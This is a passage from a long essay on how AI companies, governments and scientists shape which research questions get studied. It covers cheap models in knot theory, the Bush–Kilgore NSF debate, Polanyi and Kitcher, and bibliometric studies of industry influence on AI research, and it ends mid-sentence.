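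This case is good evidence that cheap models can revive a neglected question, though Lipshitz is an expert who helped to invent the objects he was studying. He also chose a problem that suited the model, since it needed elementary algebra that a model could produce fairly reliably and a person could check line by line. A parasitologist might use her subscription to find a candidate drug, but she couldn't check it that way and would still have to pay for the cells, the mice and the trial.

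Other knot theorists are trying similar things. *Genus zero simple knots* (2026) was written without AI, but its authors then asked a model to prove one of their theorems with similar techniques. The model's proof was about as long as theirs but lacked any geometric intuition, and one of them plans to develop the argument further. In *Merge Trees of Length-Filtered Lattice Knot Spaces* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposed one of the constructions.

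Lipshitz's project also shows how a model owner's decisions affect an individual user. Partway through, Anthropic began to charge extra for Fable 5, and Lipshitz moved to a newer model, Opus 5, that his subscription covered. The change did him no obvious harm, because the company offered a good substitute and he was in no hurry. It might have done more harm to someone racing a rival to a famous result.

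### When a year's lead decides

Older AI capabilities are getting cheaper, but the newest ones are getting more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, as models have grown larger and reasoned at greater length. Scientists usually give most of the credit to whoever solves a problem first. If a company can pay $13,000 for an answer today, a laboratory that can afford only $1,000 will have to wait a year for the price to fall, and by then the result will already be published.

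In *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research*, John Hammersley, a co-founder of the scientific writing service Overleaf, predicts that nearly all future AI discoveries in mathematics and the life sciences will come through private laboratories and the researchers who have access to them. His main example is Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who used Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, which had been open for decades, concerned when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

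Alpöge's result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Lipshitz had some access to Fable 5 through a $20 subscription. Alpöge may have had more time on the model or better tools, since company employees usually have both, but the public could still buy much of the ability behind this famous result.

A lead also matters much less for neglected questions, because no one is racing to answer them. Three students had turned down Lipshitz's problem, so he could have waited another year with little fear that someone would beat him to it. The same is true of the parasite drug. Waiting a year delays the scientist's work but doesn't lose her the discovery, as it can in a crowded field, although the delay may hurt patients more than it hurts her. Cheap models therefore help most with the questions that pessimists expect companies to ignore.

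Cheaper models do less to change who dominates a field, because prices fall for companies too. Suppose a company spends 10,000 times as much on AI research as a laboratory does. If prices fall 13-fold and neither changes its budget, each can ask 13 times as many questions, and the company still asks 10,000 times as many as the laboratory. The company may even pull further ahead, since CatalystNeuro expects lower prices to increase total spending on AI, and companies have more to spend.

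Seskir (2026), in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, sees Lipshitz's project as a sign of how much more science individuals could do, but expects so many papers that researchers will find it harder to spot what matters. If researchers, who can't read everything, rely on an AI system to summarise their field, its choice of sources will affect which work they notice. The parasitologist could then answer her question and still struggle to get anyone to build on it. For a neglected disease, though, her answer would be much better than none, even if few people noticed it.

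### Projects too big for a subscription

Some research needs a great deal of compute, no matter how cheap a single answer is. For example, finding out how a new training method behaves in a very large model requires training one. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend about two-thirds as much in a year as the US federal government spent on basic research in 2024. Most of this money probably goes to serving customers and building models rather than to science, but the compute gives the company a wider choice of experiments than any university has.

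Optimists can reply that companies sometimes do the expensive part and let everyone else use the result. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. After its breakthrough in 2020, the company published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those then catalogued, including proteins from organisms that interest no drug company. Adding another organism took so little extra effort that nobody had to argue for including a particular parasite.

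AlphaFold also fits the pessimists' account of which questions attract companies. Biologists had spent decades filling a public archive with measured protein shapes, which gave Google DeepMind examples to train on and correct answers to score its predictions against. Few problems in biology have a comparable archive. A predicted shape helps only with an early step. It might show the parasitologist where a drug could attach to a protein, but she would still need money to find and test a suitable molecule. AlphaFold therefore made many more questions feasible, but funders kept much of their influence over which ones biologists pursued.

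Anthropic has announced a plan closer to what she needs. Hammersley cites a CNBC report in which the company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said its new drug discovery programme would focus on treatments for "neglected" diseases. A cure for a disease of the poor would be a clear exception to Arrow's argument that companies avoid research whose benefits they can't capture. But this is only a plan so far, and the company could drop it if money gets tight. AlphaFold's contribution would be much harder to undo, because scientists around the world can keep their own copies of its predictions.

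## The case for public direction and the case for self-government by scientists

Many people who distrust companies' choices disagree about who should choose instead. Supporters of public direction want citizens or their governments to set science's priorities, because the public pays for much of the work and lives with the results. Supporters of self-government want scientists to set them, arguing that scientists know best which questions are ready for an answer. In the 1940s, the US Congress debated this for five years while trying to set up a new agency to fund research.

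### Bush against Kilgore

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, admired how the government directed science during the Second World War and wanted it to continue doing so in peacetime. He introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945. In his short history *The National Science Foundation*, Mazuzan, the foundation's own historian, writes that Kilgore wanted an agency that answered to politicians, paid for applied as well as basic research, included the social sciences and spread its money around the country.

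Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, agreed that the government should keep funding research but did not want it to direct the work. He arranged for President Roosevelt to ask him for a report, and used it to promote a rival plan. *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) proposed an agency that would pay university scientists to work on subjects they chose. M. Anthony Mills (2026) compares the two plans in *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?*. Kilgore wanted a director advised by a board that included labour, farming and small business, whereas Bush wanted a part-time board of distinguished private citizens to set policy and appoint the director, which would limit politicians' influence.

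Congress passed a bill similar to Bush's proposal in 1947, and President Truman vetoed it. His veto message, published by the Truman Library, objected that the bill gave full authority over the new agency to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. Most of them would also work for institutions that could apply for the agency's grants. Truman thought such an agency would be "divorced from control by the people".

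As Mills points out, Truman's "control by the people" meant control by the president. The two sides compromised in 1950. The president would appoint both the director and the board, with the Senate's consent, but the director would need the board's approval for the most important decisions.

By then, other agencies had taken over much of the work. The Atomic Energy Commission supported physics, the National Institutes of Health supported medicine, and the Navy paid for basic research largely unrelated to ships. The new National Science Foundation (NSF) received $3.5 million for its first full year, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed. The long dispute between Kilgore and Bush helped to leave the country with several leading science agencies, although both men had wanted one.

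### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known argument for self-government in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagines a group of people who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person would alone. They work fastest in sight of one another, because each time someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step. Scientists coordinate in the same way, without a planner, by reading each other's published results and adjusting their own plans.

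Polanyi also explains how scientists decide which work deserves support. Nobody can judge more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these areas overlap to cover all of science. Together, scientists can assess whether work is plausible, valuable and original. Polanyi argues that funders should then move money from exhausted subjects to the ones where the best new work is appearing. He did not mind whether the money was public or private, as long as the people who gave it out followed scientific opinion, which a company that chooses projects for profit does not do.

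Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His main argument against planning is that nobody can predict what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about technical uses of the theory of relativity, then 40 years old. Neither could think of one, a few months before the first atomic bombs exploded.

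Polanyi also described a failed attempt at planning. In 1945, the committee that funded British universities worried that the universities were hiring by fashion, and asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial. A year later, the society sent universities seven main recommendations, which seem to have had almost no effect. Polanyi thought this proved that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices, but it proves less than that. The universities were free to ignore the recommendations, and a funder that offers money for neglected work has much more influence.

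Polanyi's argument is also narrower than it first appears. He set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, so his claim that nobody can steer science doesn't cover a search for a particular drug. The jigsaw analogy also assumes a single picture. It explains how people who watch each other can finish a puzzle quickly, but not how they should choose which puzzle to start. Polanyi wanted money to follow distinguished scientists, which would disadvantage a parasitologist whose subject attracts few of them. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but would moderate his main conclusions.

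Under Polanyi's argument, private models create a problem because scientists can adjust their work only to results they know about. If a company uses an internal model to solve part of a scientific problem and keeps the answer secret, other scientists cannot build on it.

### What informed citizens would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed a standard for choosing research questions, which he calls well-ordered science. A research agenda is well ordered if it matches the one that an imagined group would choose. The group represents every point of view in the human population, including those of people not yet born. Scientists would tell the group which projects are feasible and what they might lead to. The members would then listen to each other, revise their preferences and try to satisfy the wishes that the others end up with. As Richardson explains in a review, Kitcher rejects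 both a science that answers only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", or majority rule by people who know little about the subject.

Nobody could hold such a meeting, and Kitcher thinks imitating it with a whole population would be a very bad idea. He wants institutions, of whatever kind, that produce roughly the same results.

Kitcher thinks he can predict part of the answer for medicine. In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (2009), Reiss and Kitcher argue that if two diseases are about equally tractable, each should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. A lung infection that does twice as much harm as a certain cancer should get about twice as much. They measure harm in years of healthy life lost. In 2001, the world lost 1.47 billion of these years to disease and spent $105.9 billion on health research, or about $72 per year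 lost. By this standard, a disease's fair share is $72 for each healthy year lost to it.

| Disease | Healthy years lost, 2001 | Research money | Fair share at $72 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46 million | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Tuberculosis | 35 million | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 148 million | $9.4 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Diabetes | 16 million | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion |

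By this measure, malaria research received about a twelfth of its fair share, and diabetes research received about 40% more than its share. The figures are 25 years old, so they are more useful for illustrating the principle than for estimating today's gap.

Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's group would decide. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar but much simpler thought experiment to find principles of justice. His imaginary choosers know nothing about their own circumstances and pick from a short list, yet philosophers still argue about which principles they would pick. Kitcher's group has to decide, on behalf of everyone, how much to spend on every project in every field. Counting the years of healthy life that research adds doesn't help the group compare malaria research with cosmology. Even within medicine,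 rather than maximize healthy years, the group might put the worst-off patients first, or spend equally on two diseases although one is harder to treat.

This objection matters less when the imbalance is very large. In 2001, putting the poorest patients first, or spending equally on each disease, would also have shifted money from diabetes to malaria. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what would be perfect. But where reasonable principles lead to different choices, as they might between a battery and a telescope, Kitcher's standard gives a funder little guidance.

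Other critics dispute the standard itself. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's arguments do not justify measuring science against an imaginary deliberation. Wang (2025), in *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research*, points out that estimates of disease burden count only the immediate causes of ill health, so the principle neglects social causes and the public health research that studies them. Reiss and Kitcher note that Chagas disease, for example, spreads in cracked, substandard housing, so a study of cheap building repairs might prevent more illness than a new drug. A budget organised by disease could easily leave out such a study.

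### Taxpayers and patients

People who favour public direction make two claims. The first is that taxpayers should have a say because they pay. Mills credits Truman and his allies with foreseeing that government funding would make scientists compete for public money alongside everyone else. Mills adds that populist critics from Truman to Trump have complained that leaving policy to experts hides the politics "behind a facade of disinterestedness". The taxpayers' claim is strong for federal grants but much weaker for research a company funds itself.

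The second claim is that patients should have a say because they suffer if nobody studies their disease. This applies to privately funded research too. Reiss and Kitcher's principle covers all the world's health research, and a person with malaria is no better off if a company, rather than a ministry, ignored the disease.

About 45% of the world's spending on health research in 2003 was public, yet diseases of the poor received a negligible amount. Governments answer to their own voters, and few voters in rich countries have malaria, so a rich country could follow its citizens' wishes exactly and still spend nothing on research into parasitic diseases.

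Another risk of public direction is that a president may try to tie research funding to his own agenda, as has happened recently in the United States. President Trump fired the NSF's board in April 2026. In May, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would require senior political appointees to review every discretionary grant before an agency awards it. *Trump targets science in OMB's grants revamp* (E&E News) reports that grants would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" and that career officials usually have the final say now. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that the proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. In November, the NSF dropped its plan to align its own grantmaking with the proposal, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With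 OMB, for Now*).

Mills considers White House control worse than the problem it is supposed to solve, because priorities could swing every four to eight years. He would rather give more power to Congress, which represents a wider range of interests. He wants the Senate to confirm board members again, a requirement that Congress dropped in 2011, and legislators to reconsider who should sit on the board.

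### When a government builds the machine

Emmanuel Jeannot, of the French research institute Inria, raises a similar concern about public AI programmes in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026). His main example is the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to put AI agents to work across its national laboratories. In his view, a small number of political and industrial decision-makers wrote their own aims into the programme. It covers energy, materials, biology and physics relevant to defence but leaves out climate science, an omission he blames on an administration that had already turned the department away from climate work.

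Jeannot expects the effects to spread if most science comes to depend on systems like this. Work on other questions would be slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody banned it. The programme's partners include Nvidia and OpenAI, and he expects such companies to favour questions that computers can handle and that might make money. He contrasts this with the discoveries of penicillin, prions and the bacterium that causes many stomach ulcers, none of which was planned.

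The missing climate research is good evidence that a government can build its politics into a scientific programme. The list of unplanned discoveries is weaker evidence, because it leaves out the unplanned projects that failed and the planned ones that worked. Jeannot also argues that the infrastructure will outlast the administration that built it and constrain later ones. But he writes in the same essay that AI hardware goes out of date in three to five years, and a new government could presumably use much of the same equipment for climate research.

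One advantage of public programmes over private ones is that outsiders can see which questions they leave out. The Department of Energy publishes a list of the challenges it wants Genesis to address, so people who think something is missing can complain to their representatives. AI companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell what they have left out.

### A name for every question

Heidari and Mohseni want scientists to remain responsible for choosing questions even if AI becomes better than people at research. They propose handing a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand and challenge the results, and accountable people still decide which questions matter. AI may suggest questions, but a named researcher must take responsibility for each one pursued, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They want a named researcher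 because nobody can check whether a person truly chose a question that an AI had ranked first.

They also ask why an AI that understood human values perfectly should not choose the questions itself. They answer that people partly work out what they value by deliberating, and that a decision gets its authority from that process. An election, for example, would still be necessary even if an AI could predict its result with certainty. They would, however, welcome an AI that gathered the public's preferences and suggested research agendas for people to accept or reject.

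This is only partial self-government, because researchers would choose within priorities that the public and its institutions set. Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to ask applicants how they will use AI and to keep a wide range of questions open. They favour publicly governed or open models for science, since a few companies' design choices could otherwise make some questions easier to pursue than others.

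Requiring a named person to answer for each question would work well for the parasitologist, who already has to defend her question to colleagues and a grant panel. It would work less well inside a company, where an employee could sign for a question that a manager had picked. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the scientific community's norms do not bind AI companies in the same way. Automated research also makes it harder to take responsibility for each question, because a scientist with a thousand copies of a model could sign for more questions in a week than she could think through in a year. A company could also meet the requirement by having five employees sign for 10,000 questions, which would still leave all those choices to five people.

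### Scientists' own interests

Kilgore's supporters thought that scientists who controlled research money would put their own interests first. Bush shared some of this worry. In 1953, he told a colleague that it would be "fatal" if the public came to see federal research money as a subsidy for universities. The NSF's early grants were concentrated in a few universities. James Conant, the first chairman of its board, was also president of Harvard, which made him the kind of board member Truman had warned about. He defended the policy of backing only first-rate scientists, wherever they worked.

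Scientists can neglect a question without being greedy. The three students who turned down Lipshitz's problem about knots made a sensible career choice, since few mathematicians would have cared about the answer. If everyone in a field makes the same choice, nobody works on the question. Reiss and Kitcher cite a study that found many tropical diseases get about a fifth as many research articles as other diseases with the same burden. But scientists also study what funders will pay for, so the gap could reflect a lack of money as much as a lack of prestige.

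The physicist David Goodstein, who reviewed Kitcher's book for *American Scientist*, replies that some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions, and that the present system tends to find and fund them. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but accepts this because it also keeps out cranks. Neither argument offers much to patients whose disease most scientists find dull. Cheap AI might help these patients more, because a scientist would give up less of a career to study an unfashionable question if it took a few evenings instead of three years.

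### What each side would call failure

Suppose scientists freely choose their own questions and publish excellent work for 20 years, but hardly anyone studies a parasitic disease that harms millions and looks as treatable as other diseases. Kitcher would call this a failure, but Polanyi would not, as long as funding had gone to the best scientists and the most promising work. For Polanyi, science fails when a minister or a manager overrules scientists' judgement, or when secrecy stops them from building on each other's results.

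Suppose a company, without consulting anyone, uses its internal model to work on the disease, finds a cure and publishes everything. By Kitcher's standard this is a success, because informed citizens would probably have chosen the same project, and he accepts any institution that gets the right result. Polanyi could accept it too if the company's scientists had picked the question on its merits. Heidari and Mohseni would want doctors to use the cure, but they would object if companies routinely set research priorities this way, because the people affected would have no part in the decisions.

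## How industry dominance and AI tools have changed what researchers study

AI research is the best field for testing whether companies' control of compute has changed what scientists study, because companies there have had better equipment than most universities for about a decade. Studies consistently find that companies' role in the field has grown. The reason topics changed is less clear, because three explanations fit many of the same facts.

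Companies may have steered the field by funding some work over other work or by choosing which tools to release. Or researchers may have chosen the methods that got the best results. In the 2010s, deep learning, which trains networks of many simple units on large datasets, began to beat older methods, and scientists might have switched to it regardless of who owned the chips. A third possibility is that people who would have picked their own questions at a university took jobs where an employer picked the questions. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, independent grants would weaken a company's influence, but they wouldn't stop researchers from choosing a method because it gets results.

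### Which universities lost ground

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) draws on 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work, covering 2000 to 2019. Its starting point is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identified objects in photographs. A deep learning program trained on graphics chips designed for video games surprised most experts with how well it did. After that, AI research needed more and more computing power, while most other branches of computer science changed little.

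Ahmed and Wahed estimated who would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. They used synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for each AI conference out of conferences that deep learning hardly affected. Suppose that before 2012 the number of company papers at an AI conference closely followed the average of a networking conference and a database conference. That average then serves as the stand-in. If it was 30 in 2016 and the AI conference had 70 company papers, the estimated effect of deep learning is 40 more company papers.

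Their version of the method is more general. For any group of authors, it predicts the number of papers at a conference in a given year as:

**conference's usual level + change common to all conferences that year + effect of the conference's size + (conference's sensitivity × hidden trend)**

A hidden trend is anything that affects several conferences at once, such as a wave of business interest in computing. Ahmed and Wahed estimated these trends from 47 conferences outside AI, and used data from before 2012 to estimate how strongly each of ten AI conferences responded to them. They then used the trends to predict each AI conference's figures after 2012, and subtracted the predictions from the actual figures.

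| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Estimated effect at AI conferences | Effect if co-authors share the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Ranked 51–100 | 35 | No clear effect | −6.1 |
| Ranked 101–200 | 32 | No clear effect | −6.2 |
| Ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
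| Ranked 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The third column counts a paper once for every group with an author on it. The last column divides each paper among its authors, which halves the gains at the top and extends the losses to universities ranked as high as 51st. A negative number means a group published fewer papers than the method predicted for a conference of that size. AI conferences grew quickly, so a university ranked 250th may have published more AI papers than before and still have fallen short of the prediction.

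Two checks make the estimates more believable. When Ahmed and Wahed treated software engineering as if it had been the field that deep learning transformed, they found no effect on large technology companies' papers. They also found no effect when they pretended the ImageNet surprise came in 2009.

Companies published more conference papers mostly by working with universities. Papers written only by company staff rose by about 8 per conference per year, while papers written jointly with universities rose by about 41. Of those 41, 26 involved a university ranked in the top 50 and only 4 involved one ranked 301–500.

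These findings concern who publishes, which is only indirect evidence of what researchers study. If a researcher at a lower-ranked university stops publishing at the conferences, her question may go unstudied, or somebody at Stanford may take it up. Ahmed and Wahed also compared the vocabulary of the papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did, which they attribute partly to computing power. But large companies also had private datasets and expert staff, which deep learning made more valuable. The method can estimate deep learning's overall effect on who publishes at the conferences without separating the effect of chips from the effect of talent.

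### Narrow companies and narrow elite universities

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured topics directly in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using the AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics. The researchers dropped topics that were too generic or too short to be informative, leaving more than 550.

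They measured diversity in three ways. One asks how evenly papers are spread over the topics. Another adds up how different the topics are from each other, and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines both ideas:

**diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of one topic × share of the other × distance between them)**

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. A laboratory that splits its work evenly between two topics at a distance of 0.8 scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it puts 90% of its work into one of them, it scores about 0.14. If it splits its work evenly between two close topics, at a distance of 0.2, it scores 0.1.

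By most of these measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, but its diversity levelled off around 2017 and may then have fallen slightly. Deep learning therefore seems to have broadened the field at first, as people tried it on new problems. Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, and the samples of papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure.

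The companies mostly favored topics related to their businesses, writing relatively more about recommendation systems, online advertising and software for graphics chips. Academics wrote relatively more about medical scans, patient care, epidemics, law and ethics. But academics wrote relatively more about driverless vehicles too, which have obvious commercial value, so profit does not explain the whole pattern.

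The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research was usually less diverse, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five of their 18 calculations. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

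Those four universities are also among those that co-author papers with companies most often. Companies may have drawn them towards corporate interests, or the best-equipped laboratories, public and private, may have been the quickest to adopt the most productive method. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not claim to know the cause. They also note that some of the diversity elsewhere may be a bad sign, if it comes from researchers who stick to old methods out of habit or lack the hardware for new ones.

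Companies' own papers probably can't account for the levelling off. Companies made up less than 20% of participants in AI research, and their share had not risen much in the preceding years, so any large effect would have to come through their influence on other researchers. Papers with a company author got about twice as many citations, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. But citations are only evidence of attention, since a researcher can cite Google's work without changing what she studies.

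Klinger and colleagues also describe how Google opposed its researchers' publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. The dispute ended with the dismissal of two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. This is good evidence that a company may resist research that criticises its products, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

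### What academics study without the chips

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic laboratories built about 65% of large AI models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Large models here are notable models in the top quarter for compute at the time. In 2022, teams from industry alone built about 81% of them.

Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning, published between 2012 and 2021, to see whether academics had also left the topics that need the most compute. They counted terms such as "GPU" (a graphics chip) and "large-scale" in the abstracts. Where such terms became 10% more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. In natural language processing, the branch that produced today's chatbots, it fell by 2.43%.

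This is consistent with academics retreating from expensive topics, but the measure is rough. An author can call a modest experiment "large-scale". The share of papers written only by academics also falls when academics stay in a topic and add a co-author from a company. Ahmed and Wahed found that joint papers grew five times as much as company-only ones, so some of the apparent retreat is probably academics collaborating with companies.

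Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware that authors reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The comparison is now five years old, and the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. That total doesn't measure how much of the growth reached universities.

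Many academics responded by studying models that companies had already trained. In 2018 Google released BERT, an open-weight model that analyses text. Laboratories that could never have paid to train such a model could now study how it worked. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or nearly 3% of the conference's papers.

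In this case, it's hard to tell whether Google steered academics or they followed what worked. They chose BERT because it was free and good, and nobody at Google had to approve their questions. But by releasing BERT, Google made questions about it much easier to answer than questions about a model it kept to itself. The developers of OPT, another set of open models, hoped that releasing them would help outsiders make progress on bias and toxic language. A company can therefore encourage work on a topic without funding it.

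### Models, papers and money in the latest figures

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 notable models Epoch AI listed for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is incomplete, but its selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

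Universities, however, produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12% from government institutions and 11% from industry. There are still many academics who could study a topic if it needs little compute or can be studied with somebody else's model.

Industry alone also produced fewer of the most-cited AI publications, with 19 of the top 100 from 2022 but only six from 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six must exclude at least some papers that companies wrote with universities. The fall may also mean that companies publish less of their best work. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Studies based on publications miss the questions that companies pursue in secret, and they miss more as secrecy increases.

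Grants are a more direct form of influence than co-authorship, because a funder can choose what to pay for. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for industry funders. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half the papers. These are minimum figures, since some authors don't name their funders, and NeurIPS was missing from the database.

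Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded research increasingly insular, but they report that it cited other industry-funded work only about 2% more often than other papers did. They mention an earlier study of AI journals, which found that 59% of papers on ethics and society had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

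None of these figures show whether the money changed what anyone studied. A company may pay a professor to start working on advertising, or it may fund another student for a professor who already studies it. Distinguishing the two would require comparing researchers' topics before and after a grant with those of similar researchers who applied and were turned down.

### Researchers who moved to companies

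Large companies hired 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Some AI scientists earned millions of dollars a year, which most universities could not match. Another study, cited by Gnewuch and Ruas, traced careers through publications and found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

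When a professor leaves for a company, the effect on what her field studies depends partly on whether she changes topics. If she studied how machines could reason about cause and effect and now works on advertising, the field has one fewer person on the first topic and one more on the second. If the company hired her because she already worked on advertising, the field's topics stay the same. In either case, if the university replaces her with someone in a different subject, the next generation of students may never learn hers.

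The head counts can't distinguish these cases. Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers as they move from universities into companies, and checking whether organisations that work closely with companies change their topics. Such studies could separate the effect of companies hiring talented researchers from the effect of companies steering research. Without them, the evidence from AI research shows that companies have gained influence and study a somewhat different and probably narrower set of topics, but not how far they have changed what other people study.

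### When other scientists adopt AI

Most scientists don't build AI, but a growing number use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics to avoid confusing the use of AI with its invention. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75%, from their titles and abstracts. Its labels matched those of human experts fairly well.

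Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for others. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to try new tools, which would exaggerate the benefit. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage in papers and citations when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully establish cause and effect.

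To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where papers about similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the diameter of the area each batch covered, which they call its knowledge extent. The typical batch of AI papers had a knowledge extent 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

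The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. More than 99% of papers over the whole period didn't, so the figure doesn't show that science has lost 4.63% of its topics. It's better evidence of what might happen if everyone worked the way AI users do now. Part of the gap may also come from shared vocabulary. Two medical papers that both describe neural networks could sit close together on the map even if one is about malaria and the other about broken bones.

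*When AI Meets Science* (2026) supports the finding with a simpler measure, the share of papers in a field's five most popular topics. In most fields that share is 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI. Papers that report other methods are no more concentrated than papers that report no method, so the clustering seems particular to AI. Shared vocabulary could still affect this result if it influences how a database assigns papers to topics.

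Hao and colleagues also examined why scientists use AI more on some topics than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders made almost no difference, but the amount of available data mattered a lot. Among these studies, this is the most direct test of the competing explanations, and it favours the view that researchers follow what works. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give a reason to expect this. They treat AI as a better way to search huge numbers of combinations, and argue that it is more useful in data-rich biology than in parts of physics with few anomalies to learn from.

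AI tools can draw researchers toward questions that already have plenty of data. A parasitologist studying the shapes of a parasite's proteins has a large public archive and excellent tools, but to study why families in one village keep getting reinfected, she has to collect the data herself before AI can help much. She might choose the proteins even if no company had ever given her money or advice.

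Companies could still have some influence over what researchers study when they choose which tools to build, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. A test of funders' priorities would not detect this influence.

### Crowds that don't talk to each other

Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing a typical AI paper cover a slightly wider area than those citing other papers, so the narrowing doesn't come from AI papers inspiring only narrow work. But the papers citing an AI paper cite each other 22% less often. Many researchers gather around the same well-known result without building on one another's work, forming what Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds", and some end up doing almost the same study.

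This would have worried Polanyi, who compared science to a jigsaw puzzle that gets finished quickly only if everyone watches where the others put their pieces. AI might help if scientists used it to find out who else was working on their problems. But if each scientist uses it mainly to write more papers, everyone will have more papers to keep up with.

Some concentration is useful because several groups studying the same question can catch each other's mistakes and reach a practical answer sooner. But other questions are then neglected. Hao and colleagues are particularly concerned about those on the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce.

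### Whether science as a whole has narrowed

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found much less change across whole disciplines. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they compared pairs of papers by their technical terms and scored the difference from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap).

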